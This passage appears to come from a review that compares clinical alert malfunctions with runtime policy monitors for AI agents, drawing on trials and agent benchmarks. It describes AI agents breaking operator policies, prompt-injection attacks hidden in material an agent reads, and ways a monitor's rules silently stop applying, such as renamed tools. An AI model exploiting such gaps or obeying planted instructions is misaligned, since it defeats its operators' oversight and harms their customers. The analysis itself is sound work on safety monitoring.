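After this discovery, Wright and colleagues graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One graph showed that an alert recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped firing in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as normal.

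An engineer had added two conditions to the rule, one for the patient's sex and one for smoking, but hadn't entered the values to match. The system treated a condition with no values as false, so the alert could never fire. The engineer may have meant to edit a different rule. Over 850 days, the hospital lost an estimated 176,708 alerts for a test that state law requires.

The investigators struggled to establish even this much. Engineers had to record every change by hand in a separate log, but it had no entry for this rule since 2006. A fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of changes. The investigators finally had backup tapes from before and during the malfunction restored, and compared the two versions of the rule. Someone had later removed the stray conditions, again without recording the change.

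Brigham and Women's had built its own record system, so other hospitals might have hoped that their commercial products were safer. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which the staff had noticed:

- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a placeholder entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, pharmacy staff added the real entry. Clinicians began choosing it, and the alert almost stopped.
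- Staff switched off an influenza vaccine alert after each season and twice forgot to switch it back on.
- An alert about missing height measurements applied to one cancer clinic. When the clinic's entry in the scheduling system closed, the alert stopped.
- An engineer expanded the list of drugs that should suppress a heart disease alert. The alert then fired at least twice as often instead of less, and nobody could explain why.

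Another nine suspicious patterns remained unexplained, so four is a minimum. At the confirmed rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have slightly more than one new malfunction a year.

A rule can also fail because a new product enters the market. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, including one in which an alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. The list of such drugs included varenicline, which was then available only as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The hospital's drug database automatically added the spray to the list, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers discovered the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for it.

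Such failures appear to be common. Wright's 2016 team surveyed a mailing list for hospitals' chief medical information officers. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. People who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so the survey cannot give a national rate. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with changes to codes and with software upgrades.

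### Why missing alerts last longer than false ones

The four malfunctions in the 2016 study differed greatly in how long they lasted.

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | New drug code | 9,774 missing | Over three years | Chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers' graphs, after it had ended |
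| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Reports from many users |
| Antiplatelet drug for heart disease | Fault in an outside drug database | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Reports from users |

After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders to order a mammogram and a cervical smear. Any doctor who opened it could see that something was wrong. A missing alert is harder to notice, because the doctor would have to remember that the alert exists, realise that this patient qualifies, and wonder why it hasn't appeared, and a doctor who did all that would hardly need the alert. Even if the doctor notices, a single missing alert looks like an ordinary exception, and only someone who counts alerts across many patients can see the pattern.

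The 2022 series supports this explanation. According to its report, users' comments revealed three of the nine faults, and in all three the alert fired when it shouldn't have. One clinician wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" when overriding a warning about the transplant drug ciclosporin.

Hospitals nevertheless rely heavily on complaints to find malfunctions. In the survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, while nine had found them through testing and six by reviewing reports on the alerts' performance.

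Whether a fault produces missing or false alerts depends on how the rule uses the affected fact. These four cases all involve a list of drugs:

| | The alert fires if the patient takes a listed drug | The alert fires unless the patient takes a listed drug |
|---|---|---|
| **The list loses a drug** | Missing alerts: amiodarone | False alerts: antiplatelet drugs |
| **The list gains a wrong drug** | False alerts: ciclosporin eye drops | Missing alerts: varenicline nasal spray |

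Before anything breaks, an institution can use this table to identify which faults would be silent for each rule and spend its limited testing time on those.

### Tests, firing rates and owners

Regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that old functions still work, are an obvious defence. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a hospital can automate them for a commercial record system. The team wrote each requirement for an alert as a row in a table, and a program compared the table with the alert's actual settings. It found one alert that would stay off for 2 hours after a nurse's response instead of the intended 24. The hospital's full set of tests made 6,126 checks in under three minutes.

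The study shows that such testing is practical, but it did not measure whether testing reduces malfunctions. A test that compares settings would have caught the stray conditions in the lead alert, but it would have passed the amiodarone alert every day for three years because that rule's settings had not changed.

Catching that fault requires a test patient who should trigger the alert. A test patient from before November 2009 would still have had the old drug code, so the alert would have kept firing correctly. To expose the fault, the tester would have had to enter a new amiodarone prescription through the current system, with a start date more than a year in the past.

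Monitoring how often each alert fires can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, a method from manufacturing. The chart takes an alert's average monthly count, *c*, and sets limits around it:

```
upper limit = c + 3 × √c
lower limit = c − 3 × √c
```

For an alert that averages 100 firings a month, the limits are 70 and 130, and a count outside them is a signal. The team also treated three other patterns as signals: two of three consecutive months more than 2 × √*c* from the average in the same direction, eight consecutive months all above or all below the average, and six months of steady rise or fall.

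The charts worked for 154 of the 226 alerts, since the rest had no stable average. They flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies that an expert saw in the graphs of those alerts. They also flagged 44 alerts in which the expert saw nothing unusual, so only 29 percent of the flagged alerts matched the expert's judgement. These figures measure agreement with the expert rather than with confirmed faults, most of which the study could not establish.

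The formula also shows how poorly this method suits rare events. An alert that averages four firings a month has a lower limit below zero, so even complete silence stays within the limits. Applying the team's tests to an alert that stops entirely gives these delays:

| Average firings per month | Silent months before the chart gives a signal |
|---|---|
| More than 9 | 1 |
| More than 4, up to 9 | Up to 2 |
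| 4 or fewer | Up to 8 |

For rare but serious events, counting the harm itself may work better than counting alerts. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) describes a Korean hospital that introduced a system to warn about or block dangerous drug orders. Researchers counted orders above the maximum dose and found nine after the system went live. This led them to an error in the program, and they found no more such orders after it was corrected.

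The evidence is weakest for giving each rule a named owner. None of these studies compared hospitals that did this with hospitals that didn't. Ownership was clearly not enough on its own, since Brigham and Women's had a team in charge of its rules and the Oregon analysts knew that reactivating the influenza alert was their job.

An owner also needs to hear about other people's changes. The staff who change a drug code often work on a different part of the record system and may not know which alerts use it. The 2016 study recommends software that lists every affected rule when someone changes a code, and a second analyst to test each rule. Prictor quotes Stone, who called it "a daunting task" to track all the outside systems and retest the rules before each upgrade.

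Even a diligent owner may be unable to reconstruct what a rule used to do. Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues surveyed people who use a shared collection of medical vocabularies for research (*Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*, 2026). Some reported that when a vocabulary's hierarchy changed, the same definition selected a different set of codes. Only the current version was available for download, so users who wanted to repeat an old analysis needed their own copy of the earlier version. A hospital can avoid this by saving the vocabulary version with the rule.

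### Dated versions of AI specifications

AI developers' specifications change faster than most clinical guidelines. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. Its public archive contains every release starting with the second, dated February 12, 2025. OpenAI said it would not write a blog post about each new version, so readers have to check the archive or the release notes to follow the changes. Later revisions include those of December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the whole document and retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

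Anthropic's constitution has changed in form as well as content. The 2023 version, from which He and colleagues took their 56 rules, was a list of short principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer version in continuous prose. A reader can compare two lists line by line, but it is harder to tell whether a long prose document keeps a principle from the old list, and harder still to tell whether the principle has the same force.

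A clear date on the text is only half of what an auditor needs. The other half is knowing which text shaped a particular model, and the model and its instructions change on different days from the specification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its developer changelog include these entries:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2025 | New version of the Model Spec |
| January 22, 2026 | New system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
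| July 9, 2026 | Release of GPT-5.6 Sol begins |
| August 18, 2026 | New version of the Model Spec |
| November 24, 2026 | New model behind the name "chat-latest" |

We can't tell from the dates whether GPT-5.6 Sol followed the version of the Spec in force in July. Training takes time, so a developer may begin with one version and finish with another. The company may also have trained the model on a draft of the August text.

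The text can also be ahead of the models or out of date. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and says OpenAI is continually bringing its systems closer to it, so a new clause may describe behaviour that no deployed model has learned yet. The August revision removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", which predate models that work through a problem before answering.

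Guo and Wolfe's evaluation suite measures how well a model follows the Spec, which is more useful to most users than knowing how the model was trained. But the results don't show how it was trained, because a model might follow a new clause that only describes ordinary good manners, or break an old one despite thorough training. Such tests also can't cover the whole Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec includes commitments about the company's intentions in training and its limits on deployment, which go beyond a model's measurable behaviour.

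Developers could solve the matching problem by publishing, with every model, the version of the specification they used at each stage of training. Arden modules have carried their own version and validation status since the early 1990s. A model's record would show which text the developer used, but not how much of it the model learned.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company regularly replaces the model that "chat-latest" refers to, and recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production use instead. An operator who builds an agent on "chat-latest" will therefore get a different model from time to time without editing anything. This is the reverse of the amiodarone case, where the drug stayed the same but its code changed.

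### When an agent's tools or model change

A runtime monitor depends on names and data formats just as the thyroid alert did. Take the earlier rule against large refunds without approval, written for a shop whose tool is called "issue_refund":

```
Deny(a) :- Tool(a, issue_refund), Amount(a) > 200, not Approved(a).
```

If an engineer renames the tool "create_refund", the rule silently stops applying, just as it never applied in the shop that paid refunds through "update_order". A new tool that issues store credit would create a similar gap, as the nasal spray did, because the agent could then hand out money in a way that the rule's author had no reason to mention.

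A change to the approval record would be much easier to notice. If someone renamed the field that stores approvals, the monitor would find no approvals and block every refund above $200. Staff would probably hear about it from customers the same day.

The operator can make the silent faults noticeable too. If FORGE blocks by default and a separate rule allows "issue_refund", renaming the tool stops all refunds until someone updates the policy. The shop accepts an occasional interruption so that it finds out about the fault. A hospital could not do the same with a missing reminder, because there is no action to block.

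Systems that store compiled rules need to track changes to more than the policy text. AgentGuardUtil recompiles its rules when the hash of the written policy changes, which detects only changes to the text. If a software update renamed the window sensors, the hash would stay the same, but the stored rules would refer to readings that no longer exist. Including the tools' schemas in the hash would trigger recompilation whenever the policy or the schemas changed. This would still miss a sensor that kept its name but began to report how far a window is closed instead of how far it is open.

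Changing models also makes monitoring harder. If a monitor blocks 40 refunds a month and the figure falls to 5 after the operator changes models, the new model may be following the policy better, or it may be using a tool that the rule doesn't cover. The refund rule could also have broken in an update on the same day. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In Oregon, eight of the anomalies similarly turned out to be expected changes in alerting.

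The operator can tell them apart by sending the monitor a forbidden refund directly, without involving the model. If the monitor blocks it, the rule still works for that tool. The operator can then compare the shop's accounts with its approvals to see whether money is leaving by another route. Both checks are easy enough to repeat after every change to the tools, the prompt or the model, and on a fixed schedule to catch unannounced changes.

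## Trials and benchmarks: does automatic checking improve outcomes?

Even a correct, well-maintained rule is useful only if it changes what happens to a patient or customer. Medical researchers have tested this in more than a hundred controlled trials that compared clinicians with and without decision support. The evidence on runtime monitors for agents is much newer and comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with a scoring method.

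### A small average gain with a wide spread

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) is the main summary of the clinical trials. It pools 122 trials with about 1.2 million patients. In each trial, software inside the record system recommended care such as a test, a drug or a vaccination, and the researchers counted how many patients received it.

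Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, that share was 39.4 percent, so an average increase would bring it to about 45 percent.

Some systems did far better, with gains of 10 to 62 points in the top quarter of trials, so executable rules can change care a great deal. Kwan and colleagues could not explain why these systems did better. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had received the recommended care to begin with, but accounting for both factors left the variation almost unchanged. Smaller trials also reported larger gains, possibly because small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

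Effects on health were much smaller. Thirty trials counted patients who reached a clinical goal, such as a target blood pressure, or who had an event such as a readmission. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. Some of this drop is inevitable. If software leads doctors to prescribe a drug to 6 more patients in every 100, and a third of those patients reach their target because of it, only 2 more patients in 100 benefit. A rule about documentation may not directly benefit any patients. Kwan and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to consider, before installing a system, how strongly the recommended action affects patients' health.

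An earlier review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found a similar gap for long-term illness, which many of the guideline languages of the 1990s were meant to handle. The care patients received improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it. Effects on patients, usually measured through indirect signs such as laboratory results, improved in 11 of 36 trials.

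These trials measure the combined effect of the recommendation, its encoding, the local data, the screen design and the clinic's routine. Many of the systems were also much simpler than an encoded guideline, so the averages are weak evidence about the value of careful encoding.

### Guidelines that doctors barely opened

One trial of full guidelines found no benefit. Eccles, McColl and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina*, randomly assigned 60 general practices in north-east England to receive a computerised guideline for either angina or asthma. Each group served as the control for the other's condition. Every doctor and nurse also received paper summaries of both guidelines, so the trial measured what the software added to the summaries.

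The researchers compared patients' records from the year before and the year after installation, and sent patients questionnaires about their health. The software had no significant effect on how often patients came in, the care they received, the drugs they were prescribed or how they felt.

Low use of the software may explain this result. Eccles and colleagues counted a use as active if somebody went beyond the guideline's first screen, and the median number of active uses in the software's log was zero for much of the study. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the encoded advice was any good, because doctors hardly saw it.

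The researchers chose practices whose doctors already used computers during consultations, and the software was more sophisticated than any commercial product then available to British general practitioners. But the software was awkward to use. The guideline ran separately from the rest of the record system, and a doctor who left it halfway had to start again from the beginning. At first it opened whenever a doctor viewed an eligible patient's record. After four months of feedback, the team changed it to open only when someone entered a relevant diagnosis code. Training was a one-day workshop for two people from each practice.

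Eccles and colleagues also doubted that better software would have been enough. A patient with asthma may come in about depression and not want to discuss asthma, even if the computer suggests it. Administrative staff may issue repeat prescriptions without a consultation, so advice to the doctor comes at the wrong moment. They cited a similar trial by Hetlevik and colleagues, in which clinicians used a guideline for only 12 percent of their patients with diabetes.

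Another limitation is that the trial was sized to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a gain of 5.8 points, the average that Kwan's team later found. But with so little use, the system probably produced no gain.

### What ignored advice can mean

Clinical decision support systems often get little use. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found an average uptake of 34.2 percent. Only 12.4 percent of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. When one of the others finds no effect, a reader can't tell whether the advice was bad or nobody read it. Uptake was higher when developers had formally checked whether the necessary patient data were available and reliable, which is the data binding problem again.

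An override is more specific than low uptake, because the clinician sees an alert and goes ahead anyway. Hospitals can count overrides easily, but a high rate has several possible explanations. Imagine that a warning about two drugs appears 100 times and doctors override it 90 times:

- The rule may be poor. If most of the patients use one of the drugs only as eye drops, like the ciclosporin in the earlier example, the doctors are right and the rule needs correcting.
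- The overrides may be justified exceptions. The combination may be risky in general, but these doctors have a good reason to use it and are already monitoring the patients' blood.
- The doctors may have alert fatigue, meaning that they have seen so many alerts that they dismiss new ones without reading them. Some of the 90 patients could then be in danger.

A hospital can start to separate these explanations by asking a clinician to review a sample of overrides against the patients' records. It can also check which alerts are overridden. If nearly every doctor overrides one alert, the rule is probably at fault, whereas fatigue should affect many alerts and get worse as their number rises. The causes can also interact, since doctors who see many alerts from poor rules learn to dismiss alerts from good ones.

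Requiring clinicians to record why they are not following the advice may help too. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, systems that did this achieved gains 4.8 points larger than other systems. The estimate is uncertain (its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 9.6), and the systems may have differed in other ways. Only 17 of the 122 trials tested systems designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind.

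A monitor that blocks an agent's actions has no override rate, because the agent cannot go ahead anyway, so its operator has to look for wrongly blocked actions instead. Yu and colleagues did this by replaying their compiled rules over recorded runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. One rule, in a domain they used for development, would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it applied to in those runs. A rule like that almost certainly blocks legitimate work. But the method can only suggest which rules to inspect, because an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy, as the unguarded agent did in 52 of its 239 successful retail runs.

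### Measuring conformance and task completion

Agent benchmarks usually report two results. The *conformance rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the encoded rules. *Task completion* is the share in which the agent achieved the intended result, such as the right booking in an airline's database. Some studies combine the two and count only tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule, which we call *clean completions*.

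The authentication lockout was an extreme case of perfect conformance with no task completed, but conformance and task completion also diverge in ordinary cases. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) compared sixteen runs of agents on business software. Nemotron Super 3 120B complied with explicit prohibitions most often, in 95.2 percent of the tasks that had them, but ranked 14th overall.

### Results on customer service tasks

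Agent-C is a monitor for rules about the order of actions, such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order". When a model proposes a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The table gives percentages for three of the five models they tested.

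| Model and tasks | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Clean completion, unguarded | Clean completion, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
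| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

Clean completion rose in every row of the table and roughly doubled for Qwen3-32B, the weakest model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, conformance rose by 30 points, but clean completion rose by only 1.5. The guarded agent broke no encoded rules but still failed more than half of its tasks.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which a customer tries to get something forbidden, such as details of another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29 percent of them without a monitor and in none with Agent-C.

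*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds planning to monitoring. The agent first writes a plan, and a program checks it against the encoded rules before the agent uses any tools. A monitor then checks each tool call as the agent makes it. He, Desai and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Conformance was 100 percent throughout, but clean completion ranged from 9.3 to 90.4 percent depending on the model and the tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, clean completion rose from 52.0 to 88.0 percent on the airline tasks and from 46.5 to 90.4 percent on the retail tasks.

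Some of these gains come from planning, but a test with parts of the system removed shows that the monitor also contributes. When He, Desai and colleagues added the monitor to an otherwise complete version running on Gemini 3 Flash, the system still completed 62 percent of the airline tasks, but the share completed without a violation rose from 38 to 62 percent.

Blocking forbidden actions can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden action can silently corrupt the database and make the task impossible to complete. For instance, if an agent cancels a booking that the airline's policy protects, it may have no way to restore the booking. Blocking the cancellation leaves the booking intact and gives the agent another chance to complete the task.

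### When blocking costs more than it saves

The benefit disappears when legitimate work looks the same as a violation. Yu and colleagues tested their monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Several of their rules block actions on a target, such as a bank account, that the user did not name. These rules stop most attacks, but they also block a legitimate request to pay the account printed on a bill. In one of the four AgentDojo domains, the monitor reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 76 points.

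Soteria had a milder form of this problem on the Toolathlon tasks. Without Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of the tasks, but only 11.6 percent with no violations. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent, all with no violations. Completing fewer tasks to avoid violations is probably worthwhile for payments, but for a minor rule about checking a file after saving it, the operator might prefer the extra finished work.

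Yu's team also found that a monitor can reduce violations partly by making an agent do less. With the airline rules in place, the agent made 116 state-changing calls instead of 353. But its clean completion rate rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent, so most of the missing calls were no loss to customers. In retail, the monitor's benefit depends on how one reads the policy's ambiguous wording. If every change needs its own confirmation, clean completion rose from 41.0 to 47.8 percent, but if one confirmation can cover several changes, it rose by only 0.7 points.

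### VIGIL and the in-car assistant

VIGIL checks whether an agent follows the written instructions that come with a "skill", a package of tools and guidance for a particular kind of work. A language model encodes the instructions as rules, and a program checks the agent's recorded actions against them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without.

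VIGIL found 69 of the 72 violations (95.8 percent) and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 runs without violations (10 percent). A language model that judged the whole record directly found 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. One of VIGIL's false alarms occurred because the translation of a rule about bulk calendar changes dropped the word "bulk", so the rule also covered moving a single appointment. Some of the missed violations happened inside a script, where the monitor could not see the individual steps.

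These figures would look different in ordinary use, because nearly half of the test runs contained a violation. If only 100 of 10,000 runs did, VIGIL would catch about 96 and raise about 990 false alarms at the same error rates. Only one alert in 11 would be real, and staff reviewing them could develop the same alert fatigue as doctors. Li and colleagues also excluded runs with ambiguous specifications, which probably made the test easier, and they did not measure whether agents using VIGIL still finish their tasks.

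AgentGuardUtil, the in-car system from the earlier air-conditioning example, was an entry in the CAR-bench competition. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* reports the system's results on 30 tasks the organisers kept hidden, with three attempts at each. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Measure | Organisers' baseline | AgentGuardUtil |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 60.0% | 66.7% |
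| At least one success in three attempts | 66.7% (20 tasks) | 80.0% (24 tasks) |
| Success on all three attempts | 50.0% (15 tasks) | 53.3% (16 tasks) |

The last row matters most to a driver who needs the assistant to work every time, and there the system gained one task, which could be luck. *FIRE* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, ran the same agent twice on 87 tasks with no added policy. Depending on the model, 16 to 19 tasks succeeded in one attempt and failed in the other.

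AgentGuardUtil did best on tasks that tested whether the assistant would invent facts or abilities, succeeding on all three attempts in 7 of 10 tasks. Code can easily check whether an identifier appeared in an earlier reading. The system did worst on ambiguous requests, where it succeeded on all three attempts in 4 of 10 tasks. A program can confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question, but not that the question was necessary.

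Checking adds very different amounts of time and money, as these examples show:

| System and test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, customer service, Qwen3-32B | 333 seconds per task | 480 seconds per task |
| Soteria, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.32 per task | $0.80 per task |
| Soteria, Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.97 per task | $0.43 per task |
| AgentGuardUtil, CAR-bench (compared with the organisers' baseline) | 3.2 seconds per turn | 19.2 seconds per turn |

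Running fixed rules takes little time or money. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that FORGE changed average running time by less than 7 percent and model costs by less than 4 percent. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run, of which 4.1 went to translating the instructions with a language model. Most of the time and money these systems use goes to extra model calls to translate rules, write plans or revise drafts. Soteria was cheaper on Toolathlon because it used one plan for the whole task, and the agent wasted fewer steps.

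### How the two kinds of test differ

Clinical trials and agent benchmarks measure different things, so comparing a gain of 5.8 points with a conformance rate of 100 percent does not show that monitors work better than alerts.

| | Trials of decision support | Benchmarks of agent monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds to the rule | A clinician, who may ignore it | A program, which blocks the action or sends it back |
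| Cases | Real patients | Simulated or recorded tasks |
| Usual main measure | Share of patients who received the recommended care | Share of tasks with no violation of the encoded rules |
| Measure closer to the purpose | Patients' health | Whether the customer got the right result |

Researchers in both fields mainly measure whether a rule was followed, which does not show whether the rule was right. For example, a clinical trial may count how many patients received a recommended drug without testing whether they needed it. Conformance rates for agents have the same limitation. But in dozens of trials, clinical researchers have also measured patients' health, and found that it often changed little. The closest equivalent for agents is task completion, but tests with simulated customers cannot measure real consequences such as lost money or complaints.

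### Why a perfect score can hide a bad encoding

If a monitor blocks every action that breaks its rules, researchers who count violations of those same rules will find none. This result confirms that the software works and that the agent found no way around it, but the count would also be zero if the rules were wrong.

The earlier refund policy shows how. The shop forbids refunds on gift cards, but the faulty encoding left out that rule and added one that requires a receipt. Consider 100 refund requests, all recent and below $200:

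| Requests | Written policy | What the monitor does | Follows the encoded rules? | Follows the written policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary purchases with a receipt | Pay | Allows | Yes | Yes |
| 12 ordinary purchases without a receipt | Pay | Blocks | Yes | No |
| 8 gift cards with a receipt | Refuse | Allows | Yes | No |

Conformance to the encoded rules is 100 percent, although the shop treats 20 of the 100 customers wrongly.

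Task completion can reveal some of these errors, because the benchmark's designers decide the right result separately. The faulty rule will make the agent fail a task if they include a customer who should get a refund without a receipt, but otherwise the error will go undetected.

The published studies contain signs that conformance scores can miss faults in the encoded rules. He, Desai and colleagues mention that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. For Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues compared their own encoding of the retail policy with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to add extra checks, but both encodings scored 100 percent for conformance and 42.11 percent for clean completion. The extra checks may have been redundant, or the tasks may never have included a case where they mattered.

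Yu and colleagues measured violations with a second set of rules, written by hand, because using the enforced rules "would be circular". They then checked these rules by having another language model judge 160 of the agents' calls. The model's judgments differed from the rules' results on 77 calls. In 30 of these the model had the facts wrong, 43 came from different interpretations of the policy, and one remained unresolved. In the other three, the hand-written rules had missed a real violation.

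Those three calls led the team to add two rules about refunds and exchanges. The guarded agent's violation rate in retail then rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, although its behaviour had not changed. The monitor's compiled rules also lacked these two rules, so a score based on them could not have detected the violations.

### An experiment that would test the encoding

A better test would compare the monitor's decisions with those of the people who own the policy. For the shop, it could work like this:

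1. Two teams encode the written policy separately, without seeing the test cases, and then freeze their rules.
2. The shop's policy staff, who have not seen either encoding, write several hundred customer requests. They include ordinary requests, attempted fraud and cases close to the limits, such as a refund on day 30.
3. The same agent handles every request several times under each of four conditions: with no monitor, with the first encoding, with the second, and with a control that interrupts the agent equally often but only asks it to reconsider.
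4. Policy staff judge a random sample of the actions that went through and of those that a monitor blocked. They see the conversation and the written policy, but not which condition produced the action. They may also answer that the policy does not settle the case.
5. The researchers record whether each customer received what the policy entitled them to, and how much money the shop wrongly paid out or withheld.

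The fourth step measures how often the monitor allowed forbidden actions and how often it blocked legitimate ones, two error rates that a conformance score leaves out. Comparing the two encodings shows how much the results depend on who wrote the rules. If the staff disagree about a case, the problem is in the policy, and no encoding could have got it right.

The control matters because any interruption might make an agent more careful. *FIRE* used a controlled design to separate the effect of a policy's content from the effect of interrupting the agent. In the shop, if the control reduced wrong refunds as much as the encoded rules did, the content of the rules would explain little of the reduction.

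The test would need more tasks than most current benchmarks have. Detecting a rise in completion from 50 to 60 percent takes about 390 tasks per condition if each condition has different tasks, though fewer may be enough if all conditions share the same ones. Repeating 50 tasks eight times does not give 400 independent results, because some tasks are harder than others. Clinical researchers have made the same mistake by treating patients who share a doctor as independent. Kwan and colleagues found errors of this kind in 18 of the 113 trials that assigned whole practices or groups of clinicians instead of individual patients.

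The benchmarks above already use parts of this design, such as separate scoring rules, hand labels and hidden tasks. A company could add the rest at modest cost by having a monitor record its decisions on real requests without blocking any, and policy staff judge a sample each week. This would reveal wrong decisions before they affected customers, but the company would still have to turn on blocking for a random share of requests to learn whether customers end up better off.

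## Which clinical lessons carry over to AI agents

An experiment like the one outlined for the shop could show how well an encoding matches a policy, but the shop must first decide how much of the policy to encode. Some security researchers want programs to enforce as much as possible, because only a check outside the model can give a guarantee. Some AI developers rely more on models that understand the reasons behind a policy, because no set of rules covers every case. A compromise is to encode a small core and leave the rest to judgement. Experience with executable clinical guidelines is relevant to all three positions, but because agents differ from clinicians, some of its lessons apply more strongly to agents and others less.

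### Guarantees from outside the model

Security engineers have long built reliable systems from parts they don't trust. A phone's operating system, for example, controls which files each app can open, so it doesn't depend on the app behaving well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same reasoning to agents. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and limiting its actions from outside, because attackers have repeatedly found ways around defences that depend on the model's resistance to manipulation. These limits hold whether a forbidden action comes from a planted instruction, an error or a goal the model picked up in training, and they still apply if the model is replaced.

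A guarantee is worth more than a low failure rate when an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99.9 percent of attempts to make it leak a file, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A monitor that sees every outgoing message and has the correct facts would stop every attempt.

*From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing this kind of enforcement to medicine, for agents that read patients' records and draft recommendations for doctors. It would compile guidelines and other rules of clinical practice into constraints on every step such an agent takes. In the paper's main example, an agent might suggest the drug cetuximab for a patient whose bowel cancer has spread and has a mutation in the KRAS gene, which makes the drug unsuitable. The program would fetch the mutation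 from the patient's record, recognise the forbidden combination, withdraw the recommendation and log a warning. A clinician would later sign a file showing which constraints were active and which records supported each claim.

Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, so there are no results on its errors or costs. They would compile only the "computable subset" of a guideline, meaning the parts that are close to deterministic, and treat the rest as soft norms, which a clinician could depart from by recording a reason and signing it. They also propose testing each set of encoded rules on past patients to measure how often it wrongly refuses and how often it wrongly permits, the two error rates the shop would need.

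*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that external enforcement doesn't show that a policy captures what people intended. Enforcement therefore guarantees only that the rule is followed as encoded.

### When the rules run out

The argument for relying on judgement starts from the fact that rule writers can't foresee every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart used the term *open texture* to describe how a general term has clear cases, but new cases can always arise that the rule's author never considered.

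Hart gave two reasons for it. People can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are incomplete until an unexpected case makes them choose. The people who wrote the park rule wanted quiet, but they had never considered whether quiet mattered more than children's toys.

More careful definitions don't remove open texture. The smoking alert that Wright, Nelson and colleagues examined in 2022 used an exact list of drugs, but it still went wrong after regulators approved one of them as a nasal spray for dry eyes. Even apparently clear cases can be difficult. In 1958, Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, imagined that a group wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. A monitor would keep the truck out because it is plainly a vehicle, but a reader who knew the rule's purpose might let it in.

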